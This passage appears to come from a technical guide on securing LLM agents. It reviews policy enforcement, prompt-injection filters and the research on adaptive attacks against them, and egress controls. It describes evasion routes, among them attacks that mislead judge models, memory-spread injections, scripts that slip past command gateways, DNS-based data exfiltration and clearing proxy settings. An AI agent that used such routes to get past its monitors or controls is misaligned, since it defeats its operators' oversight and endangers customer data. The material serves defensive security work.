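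Prompt rules are nevertheless common in products. Of the 14 production policy layers considered in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), five relied mainly on the model to obey its instructions. The paper links this to who writes the rule. Ordinary users can write a rule as a sentence, and developers can write code that runs outside the model, but the strongest controls are in the operating system and usually need an administrator or a programmer.

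A third option is to have another model judge each proposed refund. An attacker then has to fool two models, but the judge may read the same hostile text as the agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge is itself open to injection. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that spreads a forbidden instruction across an agent's long-term memory. It got past model-based access checks in four agents and past three purpose-built guard systems, including ShieldAgent. A judge also makes auditing harder. *SOCpilot* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted incident response, prefers fixed rules partly because a second model may not return the same verdict twice.

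A deterministic check in code looks up the order and refuses any refund larger than the order total. The customer's message can't change the result because the check never interprets it. The check fails when the rule is wrong, the data is wrong or the agent finds a way around it. Google's sample code has a wrong rule. Instead of looking up the order, it blocks an update to the orders table unless the text contains "149.00", the price in the demonstration. A refund of $10,149.00 would pass because it contains those characters, while a legitimate partial refund of $134.10 would be blocked, even though the agent's normal job includes making deductions. This is tutorial code, and a production gateway would presumably consult the order record, but it shows that a deterministic check can still enforce the wrong rule.

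The evidence for well-written checks is encouraging. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) ran small Python checks on tool arguments and database contents before an agent acted, and both safety and task success rose. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which applies rules to each tool call, against an attack revised to evade it. Progent had cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the revised attack reached 2.6%. They used one small model and one hand-written attack template, so a more capable attacker may well do better.

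The strongest form of enforcement leaves the agent no path to the forbidden action. The company could give the agent a refund tool that accepts only an order number and works out the amount itself, so the agent could not ask for $10,000. It could also give the agent no refund tool and have it pass every request to a person. This fails when someone later adds a tool, when another agent will act on the first agent's behalf, or when a sandbox flaw opens a path the designers thought they had removed. The company also loses whatever useful work the path allowed.

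Some rules cannot take the stronger forms of enforcement. Baracaldo separates strict policies, such as a refund limit, from fuzzy ones, such as not flattering users, and accepts that a model has to enforce the fuzzy kind because nobody can define flattery precisely enough for code. It is a mistake to use a prompt for a rule that ordinary software could check.

### Controls that look enforced

A control can exist in code, appear on an architecture diagram and still stop nothing.

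Many products can run a rule in audit-only mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Cisco offers monitor and enforce modes for its protection of agents built with Google's kit, and suggests that teams start by monitoring. That is sensible because a new rule often blocks legitimate work, and the log shows how often it would have done so. But until someone changes the setting, the $10,000 refund still goes through and is only logged. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for Kubernetes sets both "Deny" and "Audit", so the system refuses the change and records the attempt.

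If a policy engine crashes or takes too long to answer, the enforcement point must either let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Failing open keeps customers happy during an outage, but an attacker who can overload the engine can then switch off the rule. Podala Narasimha's policy fails closed, refusing changes it can't evaluate. Failing closed means that an outage in the checking system also stops legitimate work, so a company might reasonably fail open for reading delivery dates and closed for refunds.

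An agent can sometimes take a path that skips a check. Suppose a gateway inspects each command that an agent asks to run. The agent could write a script that does something forbidden, and the request to create the file would look harmless. The command to run the script contains only its name, so the gateway misses the forbidden action. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations had not tested whether enforcement holds when an agent acts indirectly like this, and puts its own checks in the operating system, beneath the tool calls. Similarly, software can ignore a proxy setting that directs it to an approved route, but a network block closes the other routes. Podala Narasimha repeats some of the gateway's rules in the Kubernetes API server, so that they still apply to an agent that gets around the gateway with a stolen token.

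Most testing checks that permitted actions work, so a control can go untested. A negative test attempts something forbidden and passes only if the attempt fails. For the refund limit, a tester would request $10,000 on a $149 order and then check the ledger, because a gateway in audit-only mode may report a violation and still let the payment through. The tester would also stop the policy engine and repeat the request to see whether the control fails open. To find unchecked paths, the tester would try the request through every tool the agent has, including its ability to run code.

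Saboo and Dong recommend running such tests automatically whenever anyone changes the prompt or the model, and publish four with their gateway. Three check that it blocks something, and the fourth checks that it allows a $149 refund. All four should pass, but the attack message that opens their post would get past the gateway's prompt filter as printed there. The filter searches for a handful of exact phrases, and the attack differs from the nearest one by a single word, while the test uses a phrase that does match. The rule on database updates would still stop a plain $10,000 refund later on, which is a good reason to check actions as well as text. The filter's failure also shows that a negative test establishes only that the control stops the attempt in the test.

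Anderson made a similar point about teams hired to break into computers. A successful break-in shows that the system has a flaw, but if the team fails, the system's security is still "unknown", because the result depends so much on the team. Testing can expose a control that isn't working, but confidence that a control has no gaps has to come from a design small enough to examine.

### "Customer records must not leave the company"

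A refund limit is easy to turn into code because the check compares two numbers. Most written policies are more like "customer records must not leave the company", which sounds just as definite but can't be enforced until somebody defines each part in terms a machine can check.

| Words in the rule | What software can check | Where the check would sit | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
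| "Customer records" | Whether data came from the customer tables, or text contains a card number | Database permissions, a filter on outgoing text | Whether notes, summaries and totals made from the records count |
| "Leave" | Whether the agent sends an email, opens an outside connection or calls an outside tool | Agent gateway, egress control | Whether showing a record to a visiting contractor counts |
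| "The company" | Whether the destination is on the allowlist | Egress control, mail server | Whether the courier, the card processor and the model's host belong on the list |
| "Must not" | Whether an authorised person approved this exact message | Agent gateway | Who can grant exceptions, for example for a court order |

Taken literally, the sentence would forbid most support agents. If another company hosts the model, every record the agent reads goes to that company as part of the prompt. Podala Narasimha lists this as a risk that network rules can't remove, since the agent has to reach its model. The business can sign a contract about how the host handles the data, send the host fewer fields or run a model on its own machines. It has to make that choice before software can enforce it.

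The sentence also forbids emails the company wants to send. For example, a customer who asks where a parcel is should receive part of their customer record by email. The limit suggested earlier, that the shop's agent can write only to the customer in the current conversation, is workable and precise enough to enforce in code.

Summaries are much harder to filter. If an agent writes a weekly complaints report for an outside supplier, it might leave out all names, addresses and order numbers but mention a dentist on a small island who returned three wedding dresses. A filter that searches for personal details would find none, but people who live on the island would know who the customer is. Whether the report identifies someone depends on what its readers already know, which a list of forbidden patterns can't capture.

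What Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript" fits here. It is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives them a chance to consider whether the access is necessary. In an agent system, the gateway can hold the report until a named employee approves it. That approval should expire, and it should cover only the exact text the employee read. Podala Narasimha's design limits approval to that text by storing a fingerprint of the tool call and its arguments, so the agent can't obtain approval for one message and send another. The system can then ensure that somebody looked at the report, but not that they looked carefully.

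### What theory says a monitor can enforce

Some of these difficulties would remain however good the engineering was. In 2000 Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what is possible for any mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts it when the next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both belong to this class. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if it is a safety property, meaning a rule that some definite bad thing never happens. Let Γ be the set of acceptable runs of a program. Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ,

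σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ,

where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* steps of σ. In plain terms, every unacceptable run has a moment after which nothing can put it right. A monitor that halts the program just before that moment has prevented the violation.

"Never refund more than the order total" is a safety property, because the violation happens at the refund. "Every customer eventually gets a reply" isn't, because a reply could still arrive however long a customer has waited. Adding a deadline, such as 48 hours, makes it a safety property, and Schneider likewise adds a deadline to a rule about the availability of a computer.

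A monitor also cannot enforce an information flow policy exactly, because it observes only one run. Whether the agent's emails reveal something about the customer records depends on whether the emails would have been different if the records had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy that implies the original. Schneider's example bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file, which takes a monitor with only two states, "has read" and "has not read". For the shop, the equivalent would stop the agent from emailing anyone outside after it had opened the customer table. This would prevent leaks by email, but it would also stop the agent from answering customers who asked about their orders.

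Schneider's result also means that several monitors working together enforce all of their policies at once. A company can therefore split a rule like the one about customer records into parts and give each part to a different control.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, whose emails and payments cannot be undone. Its central theorem states that a gate deciding before each action takes effect can enforce a policy exactly, stopping every violation and never interfering with a compliant run, if and only if two conditions hold. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate must be able to determine, from its own records and the facts it receives, whether the history so far is still acceptable. When both hold, the gate can track the history and refuse only the actions that would make it unacceptable. If the policy is not a safety property, some forbidden run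 looks acceptable at every step, so a gate that never blocks compliant behaviour has to let it through.

Ray's example of a rule that no such gate can enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but blocking it would also stop payments that would have been confirmed.

The condition about facts matters most in practice. Ray considers an email and payments assistant with three rules. It must not transfer more than a set amount to one recipient in a day, which requires a counter and a reliable clock. It must send nothing after the user withdraws permission, which requires remembering one fact. It must not email personal information to anyone off an approved list, which is the rule that applies to the island dentist. The list is easy to check, but deciding whether a message contains personal information requires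 a judge that can be wrong, and the theorem's guarantee assumes that the facts are right.

Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a given set of rules would ever block anything if the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up. This can always be determined in a more restricted language that covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions. That is a reason to prefer a less expressive policy language, much as Anderson preferred a small monitor.

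A fallible judge has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the available information determines the best possible trade-off, and that more software around the judge can't improve on it without new information. Repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If a judge misses 5% of violations and its errors are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

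Ray also measured the trade-off between stopping attacks and completing tasks. Without a gate, attacks on an agent built on a small model succeeded in 45 of 949 test episodes. With a strict gate that used another small model as judge, they succeeded in 4. But the strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls, and 30 attacks succeeded, too small a drop from 45 to rule out chance. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it. Another 5 succeeded only with the gate running, because an agent tries something else after a refusal.

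## How does a prompt firewall work, and how often does it fail?

A prompt firewall works from the wording of a text, so a stricter filter usually misses fewer attacks but blocks more harmless text. Ray measured this trade-off with a model as judge. It also depends on where the operator puts the filter and how the filter classifies text.

### Where the filter sits

A chatbot needs a filter that checks what the user types, and perhaps another that checks the answer before the user sees it. An agent needs more checks because hostile text can also arrive partway through a task. To write one reply, the shop's email agent might read a customer's message, an order record and a courier's tracking page, and any of them could contain an instruction aimed at the model. A filter on the opening message alone would miss an instruction on the tracking page. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational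 LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) lists five places where NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, can apply checks: the user's input, retrieved documents, the flow of the conversation, the execution of tools and the output.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that many of the company's live products run "prompt injection probes", which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Some also have an "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous, so an attack on those products has to get past both checks.

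When a filter triggers, it most often replaces the text with a stock refusal. It can also cut out the suspicious passage and let the rest through. In one test, a detector from the company Protect AI deleted the secret that the attacker was trying to steal, because it misclassified the secret as an attack.

Using the same filter to check both a model's prompts and its replies may add little over checking prompts alone. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested filters on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. With an older open model as the target, OpenAI's moderation service caught 39.5% of the jailbreaks from the prompt alone and 39.6% when it also read the reply. Meta's Llama Guard 4 went from 67.6% to 72.0%. Chang and colleagues' system gains more from checking replies because it uses the results to improve its prompt checks. When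 it misses a prompt but catches the reply, it adds the prompt to a store of known attacks. The store began empty, and detection rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 hostile prompts, though these came from a fixed collection and nobody was revising them to escape detection.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filters look for patterns, such as phrases that tell a model to ignore its instructions. Maiorano wrote 30 such patterns, in English and Portuguese, for a programming tutor whose students try to get it to give them finished answers. The patterns alone stopped 112 of 369 attacks. Adding checks on the structure of the text and on attempts to break out of the section reserved for user input raised that to 198. The whole pipeline took 2.5 milliseconds per query.

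Pattern matching works well against attacks with obvious wording. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested an open-source pattern filter on 8,276 attack prompts from three public benchmarks. The filter caught about 92% of prompts that explicitly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of those that explicitly asked it to send data out. It caught only 35% to 45% of indirect injections without such wording. Google's sample gateway had the same weakness and missed an attack that differed from a listed phrase by one word.

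A trained classifier handles rewording better. It is a small language model trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text, and it scores each new text. The operator chooses the score above which the filter acts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes with 22 million or 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. However, a classifier detects only the kinds of attack in its training data. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Prompt Guard caught every prompt built on two well-known role-play templates but none of the prompts hidden in an encoding. Llama Guard 4 caught all of the encoded prompts but only 49% and 65% of those built on the two templates.

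This also makes published accuracy figures hard to interpret. Munirathinam cites a classifier with a reported 98.5% accuracy and 0.5% false alarms on test examples drawn from the same collection as its training data. Real messages vary more. Classifiers tend to block harmless questions that use the vocabulary of attacks, such as an employee asking the company chatbot to explain prompt injection.

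Some filters compare each new text with a library of known attacks and flag close matches. Munirathinam built one based on a method biologists use to align DNA sequences, which can match a phrase even after someone has swapped or inserted words. It found many attacks that the patterns had missed, but false alarms rose from 3 to 13 on a set of 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain attack-like words.

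An operator can also ask a second language model whether the text breaks a written policy. This judge can take meaning into account, and the operator can change the policy without retraining the model. But the judge also reads the attacker's text, which can mislead it. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026) showed that text imitating the layout of a judge's own instructions can make it assess a harmless passage supplied by the attacker instead of the real input. Kanwat tried many variants on five judges. With the best variant for each, the judge missed at least 93% of the harmful texts it normally flagged. Retraining one judge cut the success rate of unfamiliar variants from 75% to under 2%, but an automated search then found a way past it for 47 of 50 texts.

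The last method, exact matching, involves no estimation. The operator lists strings that must never leave the system, such as a database password, and ordinary code searches each reply for them. Instructions in a prompt cannot make the search ignore a match. Because the strings must be listed in advance, the method can protect a password but not the gist of a customer's complaint.

### Why most alarms are false

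Suppose a company's model receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its filter detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. Each day it catches 95 attacks, misses 5, and flags 9,999 harmless prompts. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are for real attacks.

In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

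*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, 0.94% of alarms are real. Improving detection hardly changes this, because a filter that caught all 100 attacks would raise five more real alarms and the same 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones, which a security team could work with.

If the company lets its filter block requests automatically, it rejects nearly 10,000 harmless ones a day. If it has a person spend two minutes reviewing each alarm instead, it needs about 42 people working full time. A shop that gets 500 emails a day would see about five false alarms, which one person could check quickly. But if the shop receives one real attack a month, that person will look at about 150 harmless messages for every hostile one, and may well stop reading them closely.

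Independent tests rarely find both error rates as low as in this example.

| Filter | Tested by | Attacks or harmful texts missed | Harmless texts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based pipeline | Maiorano | 46.3% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | Maiorano | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| NeMo Guardrails | Maiorano | 0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Kanwat | 10.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Kanwat | 37.7% | 15.8% |
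| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Kanwat | 43.5% | 12.0% |
| Shieldstral 3B | Kanwat | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Kanwat | 72.0% | 2.8% |

Kanwat's five judges screen for harmful requests in general, so their rows are not comparable with Maiorano's. They do show the trade-off, since the judge that misses the fewest harmful requests also stops the most harmless text, and the one that misses the most stops the least. Some of Kanwat's harmless texts come from collections designed to trip filters, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms.

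Maiorano's 0% false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the test had only 111 harmless questions. A filter that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 111, and it would raise about 27,000 false alarms on a million harmless prompts a day. To confirm a rate of 0.01%, a company would need to run tens of thousands of harmless messages, preferably its own, through the filter. Maiorano's questions were also synthetic, and real students may phrase things differently.

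False alarms are more likely with agents because the filter runs many times per task. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of tool results and an agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Delays also add up. NeMo Guardrails took about 1.5 seconds per query in Maiorano's test, so checking 20 results one after another would add about half a minute.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how filters affect an agent's work on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks. An agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the tasks with no filter, 59% with Google's own filtering service, Model Armor, and 39% with either of two trained classifiers, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard. Prompt Guard lowered completion by only two percentage points, but it barely reduced the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack,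 from 30% to 26%.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

All the detection rates in the table come from fixed sets of texts, but an attacker can change a blocked message and send it again. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

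The researchers' automated attacks all follow a loop. A program proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system and scores the results. It then uses the best candidates to propose the next batch. In the version used against filters, one language model rewrote the candidates and another scored them, for up to 800 tries per scenario. The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked defended and undefended agents by hand.

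With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search got past Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Model Armor in at least 90% of scenarios. PIGuard had stopped the benchmark's standard attack every time, but the search got past it in 71% of scenarios, the lowest rate of any filter. Many of the successful texts read like routine notes about office procedure, with nothing obviously hostile in them, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also have stopped genuine notes.

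The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the search had access to the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, while a stranger emailing the shop would learn much less. But the people in the competition didn't know which defences they faced, or whether there were any, and together they beat every scenario. The filters slowed the search down. Its typical first success against Gemini came after 13 tries without a filter and after 21 to 46 with one. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, which is harder to trick, Model Armor cut the search's success rate from 75% to 56% and PIGuard cut it to 49%.

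The other eight defences did no better. Some add reminders or markers to the prompt, and attack success against two of these rose from as low as 1% with the standard attacks to above 95%. Others train the model to ignore injected instructions, and attack success against one of them rose from a reported 2% to 96%. A third group hides a test inside the system. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the data, not the user. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because injected text can't alter such a plan in most of their scenarios.

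He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap in a similar comparison. With a small open model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. Part of the rise may be because they ran the adaptive attacks only on 40 cases that they already considered vulnerable.

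According to He et al., these defences fail because they check whether a text resembles an injection, and the attacker controls the text. The user cares whether the agent's next action serves the task, which the attacker can't change by rewording the text. He et al. trained a model to reason about this before each step, and every adaptive attack they tried had a success rate below 10%. A better attack may still get through because the defence relies on the model's reasoning.

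Researchers disagree about whether combining several filters gives better protection. Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks to exploit the DNA-style matcher, and the number it caught fell from 19 to zero. In a separate trial against another detector, the attacks got past that detector every time, but the full set of filters caught all 20. However, those attacks targeted only one detector, and a real attacker would adapt to the whole set. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even against several filters combined.

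### A filter with no recorded leaks

One study appears to have found a filter that withstands attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues put three secrets into the system prompt of a bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets with ten attacks per round, adjusting its attacks based on each round's results. The researchers compared nine configurations, including an undefended bot, and sent more than 20,000 attacks in all.

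Deep and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1. A reply earned 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the bot's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more consecutive words from the system prompt. After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good, with a few partial leaks. They then kept going until a reply scored at least 0.9 or they reached 500 rounds.

A prompt firewall was the first defence to break, at round 39. It combined a list of patterns with a copy of Gemini that judged each message before the bot received it. Writing security rules into the system prompt held until round 49, and wrapping the user's text in markers held until round 84. Telling the model that its system prompt outranked the user held until round 247. Repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt held until round 277. The paper gives only one breaking point for each defence, so luck may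 have affected the order. The attacks usually gained almost nothing for many rounds and then extracted nearly everything in one, so a short test would have missed the danger.

Only the two configurations with an output filter got through 500 rounds without a recorded leak. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing strings from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues repeated the test three times for each configuration and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000, so the figure is probably per configuration.)

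That result is weaker than it sounds because the filter blocked replies containing literal text from the system prompt, and the scorer counted only such text as a leak. The filter had therefore almost always blocked any reply that would have scored. If the bot had encoded a password or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have passed the reply and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The attacking model also used the score to choose which attacks to develop, so the score did not steer it toward disguised leaks.

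Deep and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on future work that string matching misses reworded secrets and that encoded or spelled-out replies can evade it. The abstract and conclusion still report zero leaks without that qualification. The researchers also saw attacks reveal information about a secret through changes in how the bot refused, even when the reply did not contain the secret. Six of the seven authors work at Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper advises companies to limit sensitive AI systems to trusted staff until tools like Swept AI's have verified the defences.

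The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that a string search reliably stops a model from repeating a known password word for word, however the attacker persuaded it to try, and hardly ever blocks a harmless reply. The search is worth having because it uses almost no resources. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, as a credential proxy does, which removes the problem whether or not the filter works.

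### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

Models resist prompt injection to some degree on their own, and a filter adds to that. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with 100.

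If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within *k* attempts with probability 1 − 0.953ᵏ, or about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured figures are lower because the attempts aren't independent. In some situations an attack succeeds quickly, while in others every attack in the collection fails, so an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably in one of the latter. The collection was also fixed. Anthropic says Gray Swan took the attacks from a public competition and kept those that worked on several models, so nobody had revised them specifically against Opus 4.5.

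(Narisetty and colleagues attribute the three figures to a separate coding test. Opus 4.5 did much better on that one, with 10.0% after 200 attempts when it had time to reason.)

In July 2026 Anthropic published results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which consists of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
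| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

The two benchmarks differ, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% overstates the progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. On the new benchmark, the gap between the two companies' models is large. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services. The figures also cover at most 15 attempts, far fewer than a patient attacker would make.

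The success rate of attacks also depends on how the agent works. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Five months earlier, Anthropic had found much higher rates for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

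An attacker can also send the same hostile email to many companies. If the email has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against each company's agent and goes to 10,000 companies, it will succeed against about 20 of them. The attacker needs to try each company only once, so a filter that looks for repeated failures would not detect the attack.

### What filters still do well

Defenders reply that a filter can be worth running even if it doesn't stop every attack. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors a limited but useful part of a broader defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic notes that its own tests give attackers far more leeway than they could expect in practice. Someone attacking a live product usually can't rehearse against an exact copy of it, and each failed attempt increases the chance of being noticed.

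Anthropic measured how much probes, used as a live filter, reduce successful attacks in a coding test. An adaptive attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. For Opus 5 with time to reason, the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios broken at least once from 13 to 4. For Opus 4.8, they cut the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. They barely helped Claude Mythos 5, where the success rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41% and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11, presumably by chance.

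Filters can also improve a lot with more work. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in Claude's browser extension against an attacker that combined many known techniques. The attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved ones. A buyer who knows only that a product includes injection filtering can't tell whether it will perform more like the older safeguards or the improved ones.

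Layering defences can limit the damage as well as the number of incidents. Deep and colleagues reran their combined defence without the output filter, keeping the prompt firewall, security rules, markers and other defences. Each of these had broken on its own within 277 rounds, most of them leaking nearly everything, but together they lasted all 500. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, and the worst scored 0.1, less than the score for leaking a single secret. The scorer may again have missed disguised leaks, and this was only one campaign, but it is the study's best evidence for combining several imperfect defences.

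Combining filters helps most when the same trick can't beat them all. If one filter stops 90% of attacks and a second stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But two filters trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same rewording, so the second adds little. Anthropic's pairing of probes on incoming text with a classifier on outgoing tool calls is more likely to help, because rewording an email to get past the probes doesn't change what the agent has to do next. To steal the shop's customer records, the agent still has to send them to an address outside the company.

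## How do egress controls stop data from leaving?

An egress control acts on the connection that would carry data out, so it can block that connection regardless of what text got past the prompt firewall. Its ability to identify the connections it should block depends on how much of each one it can inspect.

### One connection from start to finish

Suppose the shop's agent runs in a Kubernetes pod and needs to send a prompt to the company that hosts its model. The agent's software has only the hostname of that company's server.

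1. The pod looks up the name. It asks the cluster's DNS server, which works like a directory, for the IP address behind the name. If that server doesn't know, it passes the question on, ultimately to a name server that answers for the domain's owner.
2. The pod opens a connection to the address on port 443, which web servers use for encrypted traffic.
3. The two machines set up encryption with TLS, the protocol behind "https". The pod's first message normally includes the host's name in readable form, because one machine can serve many sites. The server replies with a certificate that proves it owns the name.
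4. Inside the encrypted session, the pod sends its request. This contains a method (GET to fetch something, POST to submit something), a path on the host, a credential and the prompt.

Each kind of egress control works with a different part of this sequence.

| Control | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| IP-based NetworkPolicy, the standard Kubernetes rule for network traffic | Address and port | Which of the sites at that address the pod wants |
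| Rule on domain names | The name in the lookup, then the address and port | Whether a connection to that address is really for that name |
| Forced proxy, which all outbound traffic must pass through | The host name and port that the pod asks for | Path, method and content |
| Proxy that opens the encryption | Host, path, method and content | Whether this content should go to this host for this task |

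### Why lists of addresses go stale

Podala Narasimha rejects IP rules for outside services because the services are identified by name and their addresses change. A large service uses many addresses and changes them as its load shifts. If the shop copies today's addresses into a rule, the agent may lose access to its model next week, and one of the listed addresses may by then belong to somebody else. Allowing the cloud provider's whole address range would fix the outages, but it would also let the agent connect to any server an attacker rents from that provider.

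Cilium, an open-source networking system for Kubernetes, supports both kinds of rule. Its *Layer 3 Policies* recommends IP rules only as a last resort, because they need stable addresses. They suit a destination the shop controls, such as its own mail server, or a private link that gives the model host a fixed address inside the company's network.

With a name rule, the administrator specifies a hostname and Cilium finds its addresses by watching DNS lookups. When the service moves, the next lookup returns the new address and Cilium updates the rule. But Cilium still enforces the rule by address, so its developers warn that name rules share the limits of IP rules. If two sites share an address, as many do when they use the same content delivery company, a rule that allows traffic to one also allows traffic to the other.

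Patterns can also widen a rule by accident. The example in Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies* first limits a pod to one exact GitHub domain name, so a request to support.github.com times out. It then replaces that name with a pattern covering every GitHub subdomain. This saves the administrator work, but some of those subdomains accept uploads from anyone with a free account.

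### The Cilium rule for an agent

Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes paper includes a short Cilium rule that applies to every pod with the "agent" label in one namespace. It permits three kinds of outbound connection:

- to the cluster's own DNS server on port 53, with a clause that accepts lookups matching the pattern `*`;
- to the pods of the agent gateway on port 8080;
- to `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com`, Amazon's model-hosting service in one region, on port 443.

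All other outbound connections fail because the namespace denies traffic by default. An agent cannot reach even the Kubernetes API server, so if it is hijacked, it can change the cluster only by requesting a tool behind the gateway.

The first and third lines work together. When the agent looks up the Amazon name, Cilium forwards the lookup, reads the answer and allows connections to the addresses in it. The rule needs the DNS clause because without a lookup through Cilium's DNS proxy, Cilium has no addresses to allow and the agent can't reach its model.

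The `*` in that clause lets the agent look up any name on the internet. Cilium's Go documentation on pkg.go.dev describes this as a common "visibility" policy, which sends every lookup through the proxy and refuses none. The third line of the rule doesn't restrict lookups either because, according to the same documentation, name rules control connections, not lookups.

The gap matters because a DNS lookup can carry data out of the cluster. The owner of a domain can run the name server that answers lookups for it, and so can read every name that anyone looks up under that domain. A hijacked agent that runs code could put pieces of a customer record into those names. The agent's pod would never connect to the attacker's machine, because the cluster's DNS server would forward the lookups. This method is slow, but it is fast enough to steal something as small as a list of card numbers.

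A stricter clause would list only the model host and the internal names the agent uses, which Cilium requires the administrator to permit explicitly. Podala Narasimha's list of remaining risks includes the model endpoint but not DNS, and the paper reports no test of the rule. A forced proxy can also close the gap. The pod gives the proxy a host name and the proxy looks it up, so the pod needs no outside DNS.

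The gateway line moves part of the problem to the tools behind the gateway, which make their own connections. Podala Narasimha describes a case where an outside supplier changes a tool's description so that the agent puts a secret into one of the tool's inputs. The tool server's pod would then hold the secret. Default deny on that pod, as well as on the agent's, keeps it from sending the secret to an arbitrary host. Scripts that the agent writes run in a separate sandbox, which normally has no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through an inspecting proxy and a person has to approve it.

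### Why proxy settings don't contain an agent

The easiest way to send a container's traffic through a proxy is to set environment variables with the proxy's address. Most programs use these settings, but nothing forces them to, and an agent that can run shell commands can clear the variables and connect directly.

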